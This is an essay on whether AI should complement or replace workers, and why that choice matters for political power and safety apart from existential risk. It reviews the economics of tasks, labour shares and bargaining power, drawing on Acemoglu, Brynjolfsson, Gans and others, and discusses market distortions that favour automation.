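# AI that complements people or replaces them, and why the choice matters for AI safety apart from existential risk

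## What is the argument for AI that complements people?

People can build AI to replace workers or to help them do more than they could alone. The choice affects wages, and some economists and AI researchers think it also affects safety. They argue that people whose work nobody needs have little influence over whoever owns the machines or runs the state. A society that builds AI mainly to replace workers would then become more dangerous for most of its members, even if no AI system ever threatened human survival.

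Hardly anyone in public life argues against AI that complements people. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced with a warning that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signers want to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society" (quoted in MIT Stone Center, 2026). US Vice President JD Vance had promised in a February 2025 speech that American policy would make sure AI makes workers more productive (quoted in Frazier, 2025, *A Pro-Worker AI Agenda*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in May 2026 that the company wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) cites that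 line as evidence that AI companies can use the slogan without giving anything up. This is a fair point, and a reason to be precise about the terms.

### The terms

A task is a unit of work that either a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A radiologist's job has twenty-seven tasks, such as reading mammograms and comforting worried patients, by the count used in *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022). Automation means that a machine takes over a task that people did. Augmentation means that a tool makes people more productive at tasks they still do.

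Both of those words describe how work is done, whereas complementarity is an economic effect in which more or better AI raises the value of human work. The jet engine had this effect for pilots. Each pilot could carry passengers much further in an hour, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Augmentation can fail to raise the value of work. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out that an electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster, but if the price of installing cable falls by more than output rises, installers earn less. They call technology "pro-worker" only if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, which plenty of useful technology does not.

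The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the labour share in the United States fell from 58 percent to 52 percent between 1981 and 2016, and in manufacturing it fell from 74 percent of value added to 46 percent. Pay can rise while the labour share falls. If a country's income doubles from 100 to 200 while its wage bill rises from 58 to 80, workers are better off, but their share drops to 40 percent. Both pay and the labour share therefore matter to an argument about power.

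A group has bargaining power when others would lose if it withheld its cooperation. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who typically earn around $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both jobs involve preventing collisions. A school short of crossing guards can train parents or retirees in a few days, but an airport short of controllers can't quickly replace them because the training takes years. Workers can earn more when their expertise is needed and few others have it.

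### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The same economists explain their standard with an invented example about aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and the work requires vocational training and federal certification. In the example, an airline wants reliable, cheap inspections and repairs and can choose among three AI tools.

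The Automator has cameras, microphones and heat sensors mounted on a hard hat, and it guides the wearer through each job. It is meant to let "any kid with a screwdriver" maintain an aircraft. Its developers hope that robots will eventually do the physical work, but for now a person still does it. That person no longer needs a mechanic's training, so the airline has no reason to pay extra for it, and mechanics' pay falls even if the airline hires more of them.

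A trained mechanic uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes from the aircraft bay to the Assistant, which recommends tests and procedures, completes the regulatory paperwork and forecasts when the plane can fly again. It also generates practice cases, like a flight simulator for pilots. Mechanics who use it can take on rarer and harder faults. Acemoglu and colleagues rate it as much closer to pro-worker, but they caution that it lets novices do jobs that only veterans used to do, which helps novices but may hurt veterans.

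Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and then supports them on the job. It is the only example the economists approve of without reservation, because there are almost no spacecraft mechanics yet whose livelihoods it could threaten. They admit that this might make it a rare kind of technology.

A person stays on the job in all three cases, including the Automator, so keeping a human in the loop is a poor test of whether a tool complements workers. The better test is whether the employer still needs something from that person that is hard to find elsewhere. Even then, the answer depends on which workers one considers, because, as Acemoglu and colleagues concede, the Automator opens the trade to people who would otherwise have taken worse-paid work. The case is also a thought experiment, with the effects on pay reasoned out in advance, so it clarifies the definition but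 isn't evidence for it.

### From symbiosis to the Turing Trap

The hope that machines could be people's partners is nearly as old as computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) compared the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work in between. When Licklider tracked his own technical work in 1957, he found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He contrasted this partnership with systems whose designers had aimed at "replacement of men" and fallen short, leaving human operators to do whatever couldn't feasibly be automated.

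Licklider's argument was about better thinking and did not address wages or power. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected "a fairly long interim" of partnership first. An Air Force study group's forecast implied about fifteen years to use the symbiosis, though Licklider wrote that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

The political version of the argument is recent. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) argued that developers and users were deploying AI to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens, though he granted that there was not yet conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or large. Brynjolfsson gave the worry its best-known name, the "Turing Trap", in an essay a year later. The name refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson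 thinks the ambition to match what people already do has led AI research towards substitutes for workers.

A machine that can do what a worker does is a substitute for that worker, so employers can replace the worker or pay less, and more of the gains go to whoever owns or designed the machine. Most economically useful knowledge used to be in people's heads, and no one person could know enough to run even a medium-sized business, so firms had to rely on many people. Nobody can buy another person's knowledge outright, but once the knowledge is in software, an owner can buy it, move it and gather it in one place. Brynjolfsson draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, according to which control of an indispensable asset brings a say in decisions as well as an income, so workers who no longer hold such an asset lose both.

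Economic power then turns into political power, and the people who have lost out can no longer change the arrangement. Even if a fully automated economy shared its output with everyone, the recipients would depend on those who control the technology and would have little power to resist if those people changed their minds. Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a precedent. Economists proposed opening markets to make the country richer and compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and, by his account, reneged on the compensation.

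The essay's last step, from money to politics, has the least support. The economic steps rest on a worked-out theory. For the political step, Brynjolfsson offers a general tendency, the trade example, and a remark attributed to the American jurist Louis Brandeis that a country can have democracy or wealth in few hands, but not both. This step may well be right, but it needs stronger support.

His main example of augmentation is awkward too. He writes that replacing a bookshop's cashiers with robots would have saved a little money, whereas Amazon reinvented the bookshop by combining people and machines. But by his own description, the people Amazon augmented were mostly customers. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. Evidence from Acemoglu and colleagues suggests that a technology can create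 many jobs without giving workers that power. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, the vast majority in warehousing and delivery, and paid little for them because the necessary skills were abundant or quick to learn.

Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation is worth more economically. If Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless free pots and carts but no modern medicine. The argument about power would hold even if replacement were more productive, but a society would then have to decide how much output to give up for augmentation.

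### The five premises

Stated in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. Replacement weakens labour. When machines take over tasks, workers as a group lose income share and bargaining power. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *The Turing Transformation* (2023), answer that one worker's automation is often another's augmentation: digital maps devalued the London taxi driver's years of study, and let almost anyone with a car do the job.

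2. Developers and governments have a real choice of direction. "The future is not preordained", Brynjolfsson writes, and Acemoglu likewise holds that the harms come from how people use AI and are not inherent in it. A blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), takes the contrary view that millions of business decisions shape a technology's effects on jobs, beyond the reach of any plan drawn up in Washington.

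3. Complementarity can last long enough to matter. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models the relationship as a bargain and finds that being needed protects people only while the need lasts, and only if nobody can undercut them. Most of the model concerns AI with goals of its own. If AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it.

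4. Weak labour harms at least one of four things: the accountability of governments, the spread of ownership, social stability, or the legitimacy of the way a society uses AI, meaning its claim to people's acceptance. Acemoglu and colleagues sketch one route. Automation raises the capital share, capital ownership is very unequal, and concentrated wealth strains democratic government.

5. Sharing out the proceeds afterwards would not repair the damage equally well. Tadepalli disagrees and would have policy concentrate on redistribution. Gonçalves asks why critics blame the imitation of human abilities when they could question the economic model that concentrates the gains.

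The argument depends on some premises more than others. Premise 4 offers alternatives, so the argument survives if, for example, displacement has no effect on unrest but does weaken political accountability. If premise 5 fails, the danger is real but the remedy is taxes and transfers, and governments can let developers build whatever sells. If premise 3 fails, steering AI towards complementing people does little more than delay the problem. The delay might still be useful, because it would give people time to follow Mohseni's suggestion and use whatever leverage they have to secure commitments before they lose it. If premise 1 or premise 2 fails, little of the argument is left.

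People who support the general aim may still disagree on these points. Ajay Agrawal helped organise *We Must Act Now*, but three years earlier he and his co-authors had told policymakers to watch outcomes for workers and stop asking whether a given tool automates or augments.

### Setting existential risk aside

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The five premises require only that we bracket this risk, meaning that we leave open how likely it is, so a reader who puts the chance at one in three and a reader who puts it at one in a million can both follow the argument. The premises don't require us to think the risk negligible, which would need its own evidence. Nor do they require us to rank it lower than other problems, as somebody might who takes extinction seriously but works on labour markets because it is easier to make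 progress there.

Writers on the subject move between these. In testimony to the US Senate, Acemoglu (2023) left aside whether machines that match people at all mental tasks are feasible within the next several decades, but added in the same sentence that he believes they are not. His essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (July 2026), which Huxiu (2026) carried in Chinese translation, goes further, calling the extreme fear of AI misplaced and a bad guide to how people should develop it. By October, in an online debate that Gans (2026) collected as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu was proposing that the real problem is "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. He was offering a rival diagnosis of how AI goes wrong, and was quite alarmed himself. Gans reads him as wanting AI systems confined to safe domains, rather like laboratory pathogens.

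Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already criticized an earlier Acemoglu article in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). Alexander thought the article's main flaw was inferring that because AI is dangerous now, it can't be dangerous later. His complaint is fair against anyone who makes that inference, but it doesn't apply to the argument that sets existential risk aside, which draws no conclusion about later dangers.

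Existential risk is hardest to set aside at premise 3. Acemoglu expects that AI will be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely in the next ten years. If he is right, people will stay necessary for a long time and the premise is easy to grant, but the same forecast is a large part of why someone might doubt that AI could soon escape human control. A reader who expects machines to do nearly everything within a few years has more reason to worry about catastrophe and less reason to think complementarity will last. Defenders of premise 3 therefore need to give that reader evidence about work itself and can't rely on Acemoglu's forecast alone.

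## How does replacing workers weaken labour, and is any AI pro-worker in itself?

Most of the economics behind the first premise comes from the task model, which Acemoglu developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In this model, making anything requires a set of tasks, and firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Older models mostly treated new technology as making workers or machines more productive in general. In the task model, technology can also change which of them does the work. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) use this idea in *Tasks At Work* to interpret recent decades of change in the labour market.

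### The arithmetic of tasks

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, of which people do 60 and machines do 40, and buyers spend the same amount on each. The money spent on a task goes to the worker who does it or the owner of the machine that does, so workers receive 60 percent of income. This percentage, called the labour share, equals the share of tasks that people do. Average pay is the labour share times output per worker, so if output per worker is $100,000 a year, average pay is $60,000.

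Now machines take over ten more tasks, and the labour share falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If output per worker stayed at $100,000, pay would drop from $60,000 to $50,000. Output per worker would have to rise 20 percent, to $120,000, to bring pay back to $60,000. Workers end up poorer if it rises by less than that and richer if it rises by more, though their share is smaller either way.

Whether output rises that much depends on how good the machines are and how much time has passed. Say the machines do the ten tasks for 30 percent less than people did. Those tasks made up a tenth of all costs, so the saving is 3 percent of the total, and output can't immediately rise by much more than that. Pay at first falls by about 15 percent. But the demand for machines has gone up, and so has the return on owning them, which attracts investment. If investors keep adding machines until the return falls back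 to its old level, output per worker ends up about 29 percent higher than at the start and pay about 7 percent higher. The labour share is still 50 percent, so in this simple version investment can eventually reverse the fall in pay but not the fall in labour's share.

New tasks for people can restore the labour share. Suppose ten tasks appear that only people can do. If they replace ten old tasks that machines did, people again do 60 tasks out of 100 and the labour share returns to 60 percent. If they are added to the old tasks instead, people do 60 out of 110, or about 55 percent, and it would take 25 new tasks to restore the original share. A society can therefore automate a great deal without lowering the labour share, as long as enough new work for people keeps appearing.

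Equal spending on each task is a simplification. If buyers spend less on a task once it becomes cheap, more of their money goes to tasks that people still do, and the labour share falls by less. The simple model also assumes that all workers are alike, so it can't show whether the person who lost a task gets the new one.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by how they affect this division of work. *Tasks At Work* had four kinds, and they add a fifth for tools that let less trained people do an expert's work. All five raise productivity. Most of the examples come from an electrician's work.

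| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers get better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down, depending on prices | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: machines get better at tasks they already do | A lighter, faster electric cable stripper | Up or down, depending on prices | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
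| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Task-creating: people have new things to do | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | A pulse oximeter | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down | Ambiguous |

Better cable strippers leave the labour share roughly unchanged because no task moves from workers to machines. The cable-laying robot lowers the labour share in that trade, even if cabling becomes so cheap that everyone orders more of it, because robots do the extra work too.

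Automation can also destroy the value of training, but how much depends on which task is automated. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them labour, but resisted AI, including in a long strike in 2023. Studios pay screenwriters to make up stories, a skill that AI might automate and word processors did not.

The pulse oximeter, a device that reads the oxygen level in a patient's blood, is a less clear-cut case. This reading used to require a phlebotomist to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Now a medical technician can get the reading alone. The medical technician becomes more valuable, while the others become somewhat less scarce unless they can spend the time they save on harder cases.

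That leaves task-creating technology as the only kind that Acemoglu and colleagues call unambiguously pro-worker. Data science is an example of the new work it can create. The job title dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000. Amazon's warehouse pickers also have a new occupation, but the economists treat their easily learned jobs as closer to "more work" than to "new work". This makes the claim that task-creating technology is pro-worker look partly true by definition. If new jobs count as new work only when they need scarce expertise, new work will necessarily make expertise more valuable. Predicting whether a technology will be pro-worker in this sense would require knowing in advance what sort of jobs it will create.

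### What happened to labour's share

Automation alone does not explain why labour's share of income falls. Machines have been replacing workers since the first spinning machines, but in the United States labour's share rose over the first eight decades of the twentieth century and has fallen only over the last four decades. The most automated countries do not have the lowest labour shares either. In 2020, workers received 60.5 percent of gross domestic product in Northern America, 51 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 43.4 percent in Northern Africa.

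Machines first complemented Britain's handloom weavers and later replaced them. In the late eighteenth century, new machines made yarn much cheaper, which increased demand for weavers. Then factories mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, according to figures cited by Acemoglu and colleagues. The mills had little use for weavers' skills and mostly hired indentured children and unmarried women for low-paid and often dangerous work. British wages eventually rose and the labour share recovered as railways, new manufacturing industries and offices created better-paid jobs, but this was little help to weavers who had lost their livelihoods decades earlier.

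Higher productivity alone can't explain why the labour share recovered because, as the arithmetic above shows, it can restore pay without restoring the share. Automation also creates work indirectly, for example in designing and maintaining the machines, but studies of the United States after the Second World War tend to find that such effects across industries are fairly small. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute most of the recovery to new tasks. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. This is strong evidence that new kinds of work appear on a large scale, but weaker evidence about labour's position, because a new specialty may be badly paid.

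Since about 1980 the balance in the United States has reversed. Labour's share fell nationally from 1981 to 2016, especially in manufacturing. Acemoglu and colleagues associate automation with these declines but do not claim that it caused all of them. They also cite more direct evidence that industrial robots reduced the earnings of workers specialising in blue-collar tasks in the local labour markets that adopted the most robots.

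By the wage formula, the national fall in labour's share from 58 to 52 percent means that output per worker has to rise by about 12 percent to keep average pay level. Even at 1 percent growth a year, that takes only eleven years, and the fall took thirty-five. So the decline in labour's share can't by itself explain why wages for Americans without a college degree grew slowly over this period and fell in some decades. To explain that, we have to look at which workers lost tasks and which gained them.

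Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same parts of the labour market as existing work. Factories needed people to run numerically controlled machine tools, and offices needed stenographers and Dictaphone operators. After 1980, automation removed a disproportionate number of production and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial. This work often required far more formal education, so a displaced machinist could not easily become an engineer. New tasks can therefore preserve labour's share of national income while doing little for the workers whom machines displaced.

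### Which workers?

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use a model to support their point that automation for one worker can be augmentation for another. The model, adapted from one of Acemoglu's, describes a job that combines two tasks. One requires a rare skill, like finding the best route through London, and the other is something most people can do, like driving. Without AI, firms hire only people with the rare skill, because nobody else can do the whole job well enough.

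In an illustrative example, three workers have two hours each, and only one has the rare skill. Anyone can earn 0.3 an hour elsewhere. The skilled worker spends an hour on each task, produces one unit of output and earns up to 1, while the other two earn 0.6 each elsewhere. An AI then takes over the skilled task. All three workers can now spend both hours on the easy task, which would be enough for two units each. Splitting a job between person and machine wastes some output, here assumed to be 40 percent, which leaves 1.2 units each. A fifth of that pays for the AI, leaving 0.96 per worker.

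If competition between employers passes all of this on to the workers, the skilled worker loses slightly, the other two gain 60 percent, and total pay rises from 2.2 to 2.88. The engineer set out to replace a human skill but has augmented two of the three workers. With these numbers, the gain depends on some workers lacking the skill. In Acemoglu's original version everyone has it, and wages fall if splitting the job wastes a lot of output or the AI is expensive. At the costs assumed here, each worker's pay could fall from 1 to 0.96.

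One example of this pattern comes from a software company's call centre, where an AI suggested what agents should say to customers. The newest and least productive agents improved substantially, while the best gained little or nothing. Similarly, if AI could diagnose patients, it would threaten the central skill of the 760,000 physicians and surgeons in the United States, whose median income was over $200,000 in 2021, but it might open better careers to three million registered nurses. Augmentation can also increase inequality. Computers and the internet did things that no person could do, which makes them look like augmentation, but they helped educated workers most and displaced many clerks and bookkeepers.

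Acemoglu and colleagues can accept most of this. Their expertise-levelling category covers such cases, and they discuss app-based ride-hailing. According to the counts in their notes, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, though their main text gives a rise of only about 60 percent. Average earnings in the occupation fell from 67 to 55 percent of the economy-wide average. Established drivers lost, and a much larger group of new drivers got work they evidently preferred to their alternatives.

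The disagreement matters more when the subject is power. In the three-worker example, all output could go to workers before the AI arrived. Afterwards a fifth of it pays for the AI, so the labour share has fallen even though total pay has risen. The new drivers have an income but little leverage, because almost anyone with a car and a phone can replace them. Their gain lasts only while cars need drivers, and robotaxis already operate in several American cities.

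*The Turing Transformation* claims only that its model and cases make its argument plausible. It leaves open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains. If they do, even the two unskilled workers in the example may be no better off. The paper does establish that we can't infer harm to workers as a group from the fact that a machine imitates one of them.

### Can expertise become both more common and more valuable?

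In a separate reply to Acemoglu and colleagues, Gans criticises the definition of pro-worker technology, which is supposed to expand workers' capabilities and make their expertise more valuable. But expertise, as Autor uses the word, is a capability that is also scarce. If more people can do something, it is less scarce, and its price normally falls.

Gans compares expertise-levelling with education. When few people could read and write, those who could were well paid for it. Most of that premium disappeared once schools taught everyone. By the same logic, universal schooling is only ambiguously pro-worker, and Gans doubts that Acemoglu and colleagues, who are teachers themselves, would accept that conclusion.

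A reasonable answer to the paradox is that prices depend on demand as well as supply. If twice as many people can do a job but employers want three times as many, pay can rise while the skill spreads. This is roughly how a profession like data science can grow and stay well paid. Acemoglu and colleagues also say in a note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" don't always mean the same thing, so they can favour universal schooling without calling it pro-worker.

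This answer keeps the definition consistent but makes it harder to use. One of the paper's main examples is an AI aid for teachers that would identify what each pupil is struggling with and suggest how to group the class. The economists expect it to make teachers more effective and to require new expertise. Gans replies that it might equally allow more people to teach well, which would level expertise and could leave existing teachers worse off. Inspecting the tool would not settle the question, and the tool does not exist yet. The economists are among those developing it, and the first evaluation is planned for a large Indian state.

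I think Gans's comparison also shows that the definition doesn't fully match the argument about safety. Scarcity gives surgeons leverage, but the argument is about the position of people who work for a living in general. If AI let nurses do half of what surgeons do, surgeons would lose some of their premium and nurses would gain, and it isn't obvious that workers as a whole would be weaker.

 Premise 1 needs evidence about the whole workforce, and the scarcity of particular skills is an unreliable guide to that.

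### Fertiliser, bank tellers and the economy around the tool

Tadepalli thinks the category fails for a more general reason. Whether a technology makes workers more valuable depends on how buyers respond to it, which is a fact about the economy. Fertiliser, for example, lets a farm worker grow more food without automating any of their work. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers.

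Let A be the amount of food one worker can grow and e the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The derivation assumes that labour is the only cost, that competition makes producers pass every saving on to buyers, and that wages stay the same.

1. The price of food varies as 1/A, because doubling A halves the labour in each unit.
2. The quantity that people buy varies as A^e.
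3. The number of workers needed is the quantity divided by A, so it varies as A^(e-1).

If e is 1, the two effects cancel and employment doesn't change. If e is below 1, the exponent is negative and augmentation cuts jobs. With an elasticity of 0.3, a tool that doubles each worker's productivity reduces the number of workers by 38 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same tool increases it by 41 percent.

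Tadepalli's other example shows the opposite. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's job, but they also increased demand for bank branches, which helped teller employment. Tellers lost out later, when the iPhone made mobile banking possible and customers stopped needing branches. Tadepalli writes that the iPhone "certainly" meets the definition of a pro-worker technology. That seems wrong, since the definition requires human expertise to become more valuable, and the tellers' expertise did not. The example still counts against any policy that tries to protect jobs by discouraging machines that imitate workers, because the iPhone was not designed to imitate a bank teller.

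A defender of the category can reply that jobs in one industry are the wrong thing to count. Under the assumptions above, spending on food (price times quantity) also varies as A^(e-1), so when farming loses 38 percent of its workers, households have 38 percent of their food budget free to spend on other things. If people make those other things too, the money can employ the workers who left the farms, although they have to move and learn another trade, and labour as a whole keeps its share of income. If instead a machine takes over the farm work, part of what households spend on food goes to the machine's owner, however much they eat. So the difference between augmentation and automation still matters beyond a single industry, but it shows up in labour's share of income and may not show up in the number of jobs.

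Tadepalli's argument is stronger for individual tools, and Acemoglu and colleagues come close to agreeing with it. They describe an AI assistant for cleaners, developed with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It tells a cleaner how to remove a grease stain, for instance, and uses computer vision to check the result. They contrast it with Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses some of its delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technologically quite similar and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology". They admit that they can't predict whether employers will eventually find the cleaners' assistant more profitable as a means of control.

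Evidence from tools already in use doesn't settle whether any AI is pro-worker in itself. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halved the time engineers needed to write maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages. At the US patent office, almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one AI search feature by June 2024. This could free examiners for harder judgements or reduce the number the office needs, and Acemoglu and colleagues call the tool pro-worker only tentatively.

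Their best evidence comes from a Chinese delivery platform that gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot to handle phone calls with customers. These couriers had received worse reviews than colleagues with similar experience, and the chatbot closed the gap. This is an appealing use of AI, but the finding covers reviews rather than wages, and it doesn't tell us whether other couriers lost orders.

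### Employers' power

Unlike these critics, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer give technology only a small part in what happens to pay. Their report for the Economic Policy Institute, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), attributes decades of sluggish wage growth in the United States to deliberate policy choices that left employers with far more power than typical workers. They point to the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage, among other changes, and argue that talk about technology distracts from these causes. They think the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position.

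The simple task model leaves this out because it assumes that employers pay workers whatever their tasks are worth, which is a serious omission in an argument about power. Acemoglu and colleagues report rising inequality and falling labour shares across much of the industrialised world. This is some evidence against the Institute's view, since the American minimum wage can't explain what happened in Europe. But they also describe the rise in American inequality as extreme, so American policy could have made it considerably worse. Unions have shrunk in many other rich countries too, so comparing countries can't fully separate the two explanations.

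Employers exercise some of their power through technology. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and they suggest that managers in conflict with a union may automate to depend less on the union. In the model from *The Turing Transformation*, even an AI that isn't worth adopting can lower skilled workers' pay, because the employer can threaten to use it. Counting the tasks that machines have taken over would miss this effect.

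Union strength also depends on technology. A union gets results by threatening to withhold work, and the threat is weak if a machine can do the work at a similar cost. The Economic Policy Institute may well be right that stronger unions would have done more for American wages over the past forty years than different machines would have. But to win through strikes, and not only through legislation, unions need members whom employers can't easily replace.

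### A claim about the mix

Acemoglu has kept the term despite the criticism. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, a July article for *The Atlantic*, Acemoglu (2026) proposes redirecting AI away from "excessive automation" and towards pro-worker AI. The word "excessive" suggests the most defensible reading of the term, which concerns the balance between kinds of technology across an economy. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks for people, labour's share of income tends to fall. The task model explains why, and American manufacturing since 1981 fits the pattern. Average pay may still rise, and some groups of workers may do very well.

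On this reading, calling a tool pro-worker is a fairly uncertain forecast of its effects. A tool that leaves difficult judgements to a trained person probably has a better chance of raising the value of that person's work than one that lets anybody follow instructions, but demand, competition and the employer's intentions can all make the forecast wrong. A government that wants to shift the balance can misclassify some products, but it has to be right more often than chance. Nobody has yet used wage data to check whether labels like these predict anything.

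Historically, new tasks raised labour's share because people could, at least for a time, do them better or more cheaply than machines. If AI can learn a new task as soon as somebody invents it, the task raises output without creating work for people.

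## Do markets build too much replacement, and what could change that?

If firms already chose the mix of tools that produces the most, pushing them towards other tools would make the country poorer, and a government could justify it only by who gains. If something distorts firms' choices, the right policy might both help workers and raise output. AEI therefore asks which market failure needs fixing. Polluting factories did not pay for the damage they caused, but AEI, following Gans, finds it much less obvious what firms that build or buy AI fail to pay for.

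Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023) takes a middle position. It assumes that competing firms and scientists are best placed to experiment, but that their work can go systematically in the wrong direction. How far this has happened with AI is unclear. Acemoglu and colleagues think much current effort goes into automation, but they admit that the evidence is anecdotal and that no authoritative estimates exist. They also mention innocent explanations: pro-worker tools may not work well enough or may be less profitable, or firms may expect far more capable AI to overtake these tools within a few years. They doubt that these explanations are the whole story.

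### Taxes on hiring

The most concrete distortion comes from taxes. According to research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, the US taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms to automate the work. As an invented example, suppose a person can do a job for $100 and software can do it for $110. If taxes add 30 percent to the cost of the person and 5 percent to the cost of the software, the employer compares $130 with $115.50 and buys the software. The firm saves $14.50, but the job uses $10 more of society's resources than if the person had done it.

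Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, also call labour the most highly taxed factor of production. They add that more than a decade of loose monetary policy had kept capital cheap, but interest rates have risen since, which weakens that part of the argument.

The tax gap matters only for jobs where people and machines cost roughly the same. If software can do the job above for $10, the employer will buy it under any plausible tax code. Taxing people and machines equally is a good idea, but it may have less effect as AI gets cheaper.

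### Automation as a bargaining tactic

Firms can also profit from automation that makes production less efficient. Suppose a company's workers produce $100 of value and receive $60, although they could earn only $40 elsewhere. They get the extra $20, which economists call a rent, because the company depends on what they know. A new system does the job slightly worse, so output falls to $90, but it also makes the workers replaceable, so their pay falls to $40. Profit rises from $40 to $50, which gives the owners a reason to adopt the system even though the workers lose $20 and the two groups together are $10 worse off.

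In principle, the workers could prevent this by accepting $49, which would leave both sides better off than the new system would. But they would have to promise not to ask for more later, and the owners may not believe them.

Korinek and Stiglitz model a similar choice. Specialised production is more efficient, but it gives specialists market power, so firms choose less specialisation than would maximise output. There is evidence that firms aim automation at workers who earn such rents, which makes this the best-supported market failure, though Acemoglu and colleagues give no figure for how much automation it explains.

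Surveillance can serve the same purpose without replacing anybody. A firm that can watch its workers constantly has less need to motivate them with good pay. The call-centre company Teleperformance has used cameras in the homes of workers in Colombia, with software that logs people as "idle" when they stop typing and sends managers screenshots of possible infractions, such as eating at the desk.

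### What developers choose to build

An AI company that knows how to build and sell automation software can produce more of it fairly easily, but tools that require new expertise from their users may take years to develop, and workers may resist learning them. Acemoglu and colleagues call this path dependence. Large companies may also see pro-worker products as a threat to their main business. Start-ups face similar pressure because many build on the large companies' platforms and hope to sell their products to those companies or be acquired by them.

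One unpriced benefit is knowledge that others can copy. A company that works out how AI can help nurses diagnose patients pays for all the failed attempts, and its competitors can imitate what worked. A company that automates call centres faces the same problem, so copying pushes research towards automation only if automation had a head start or is harder to imitate. The economists have not measured either, and they concede that if customers want better tools for workers, developers should eventually notice.

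They also blame the field's ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brynjolfsson makes a similar complaint about the Turing test. When a benchmark compares AI with people, developers score well by matching what people already do and get no credit for a tool that helps an electrician do new kinds of work. Expecting AGI can also discourage investment in such tools, because building them seems pointless if AGI will soon make them obsolete.

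This is the hardest failure to establish. Acemoglu and colleagues say only that they "suspect" this vision shapes the technology. A developer who expects AGI soon may be making a forecast, and if it is right, spending little on tools for workers is sensible. The economists consider this a mistake because they believe AGI is distant.

### Laid-off workers are also customers

When a firm lays people off, its competitors lose customers too. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this effect. With its illustrative values, replacing a worker who earns $100 with AI that costs $30 saves the firm $70. The worker recovers $30 through a new job or benefits, for a net loss of $70. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven equal firms share the market, the firm that made the cut loses only $5 of those sales, and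 its six rivals lose the other $30.

Each firm therefore weighs a $5 loss against a $70 saving, although the industry loses $35. Installing AI gets harder with each additional task, and at the cost assumed in the paper, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, though their combined profits would be highest at 35 percent. All the firms can foresee this, but each still earns more by automating beyond 35 percent, whatever the others do. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent because it would bear the full $35 loss.

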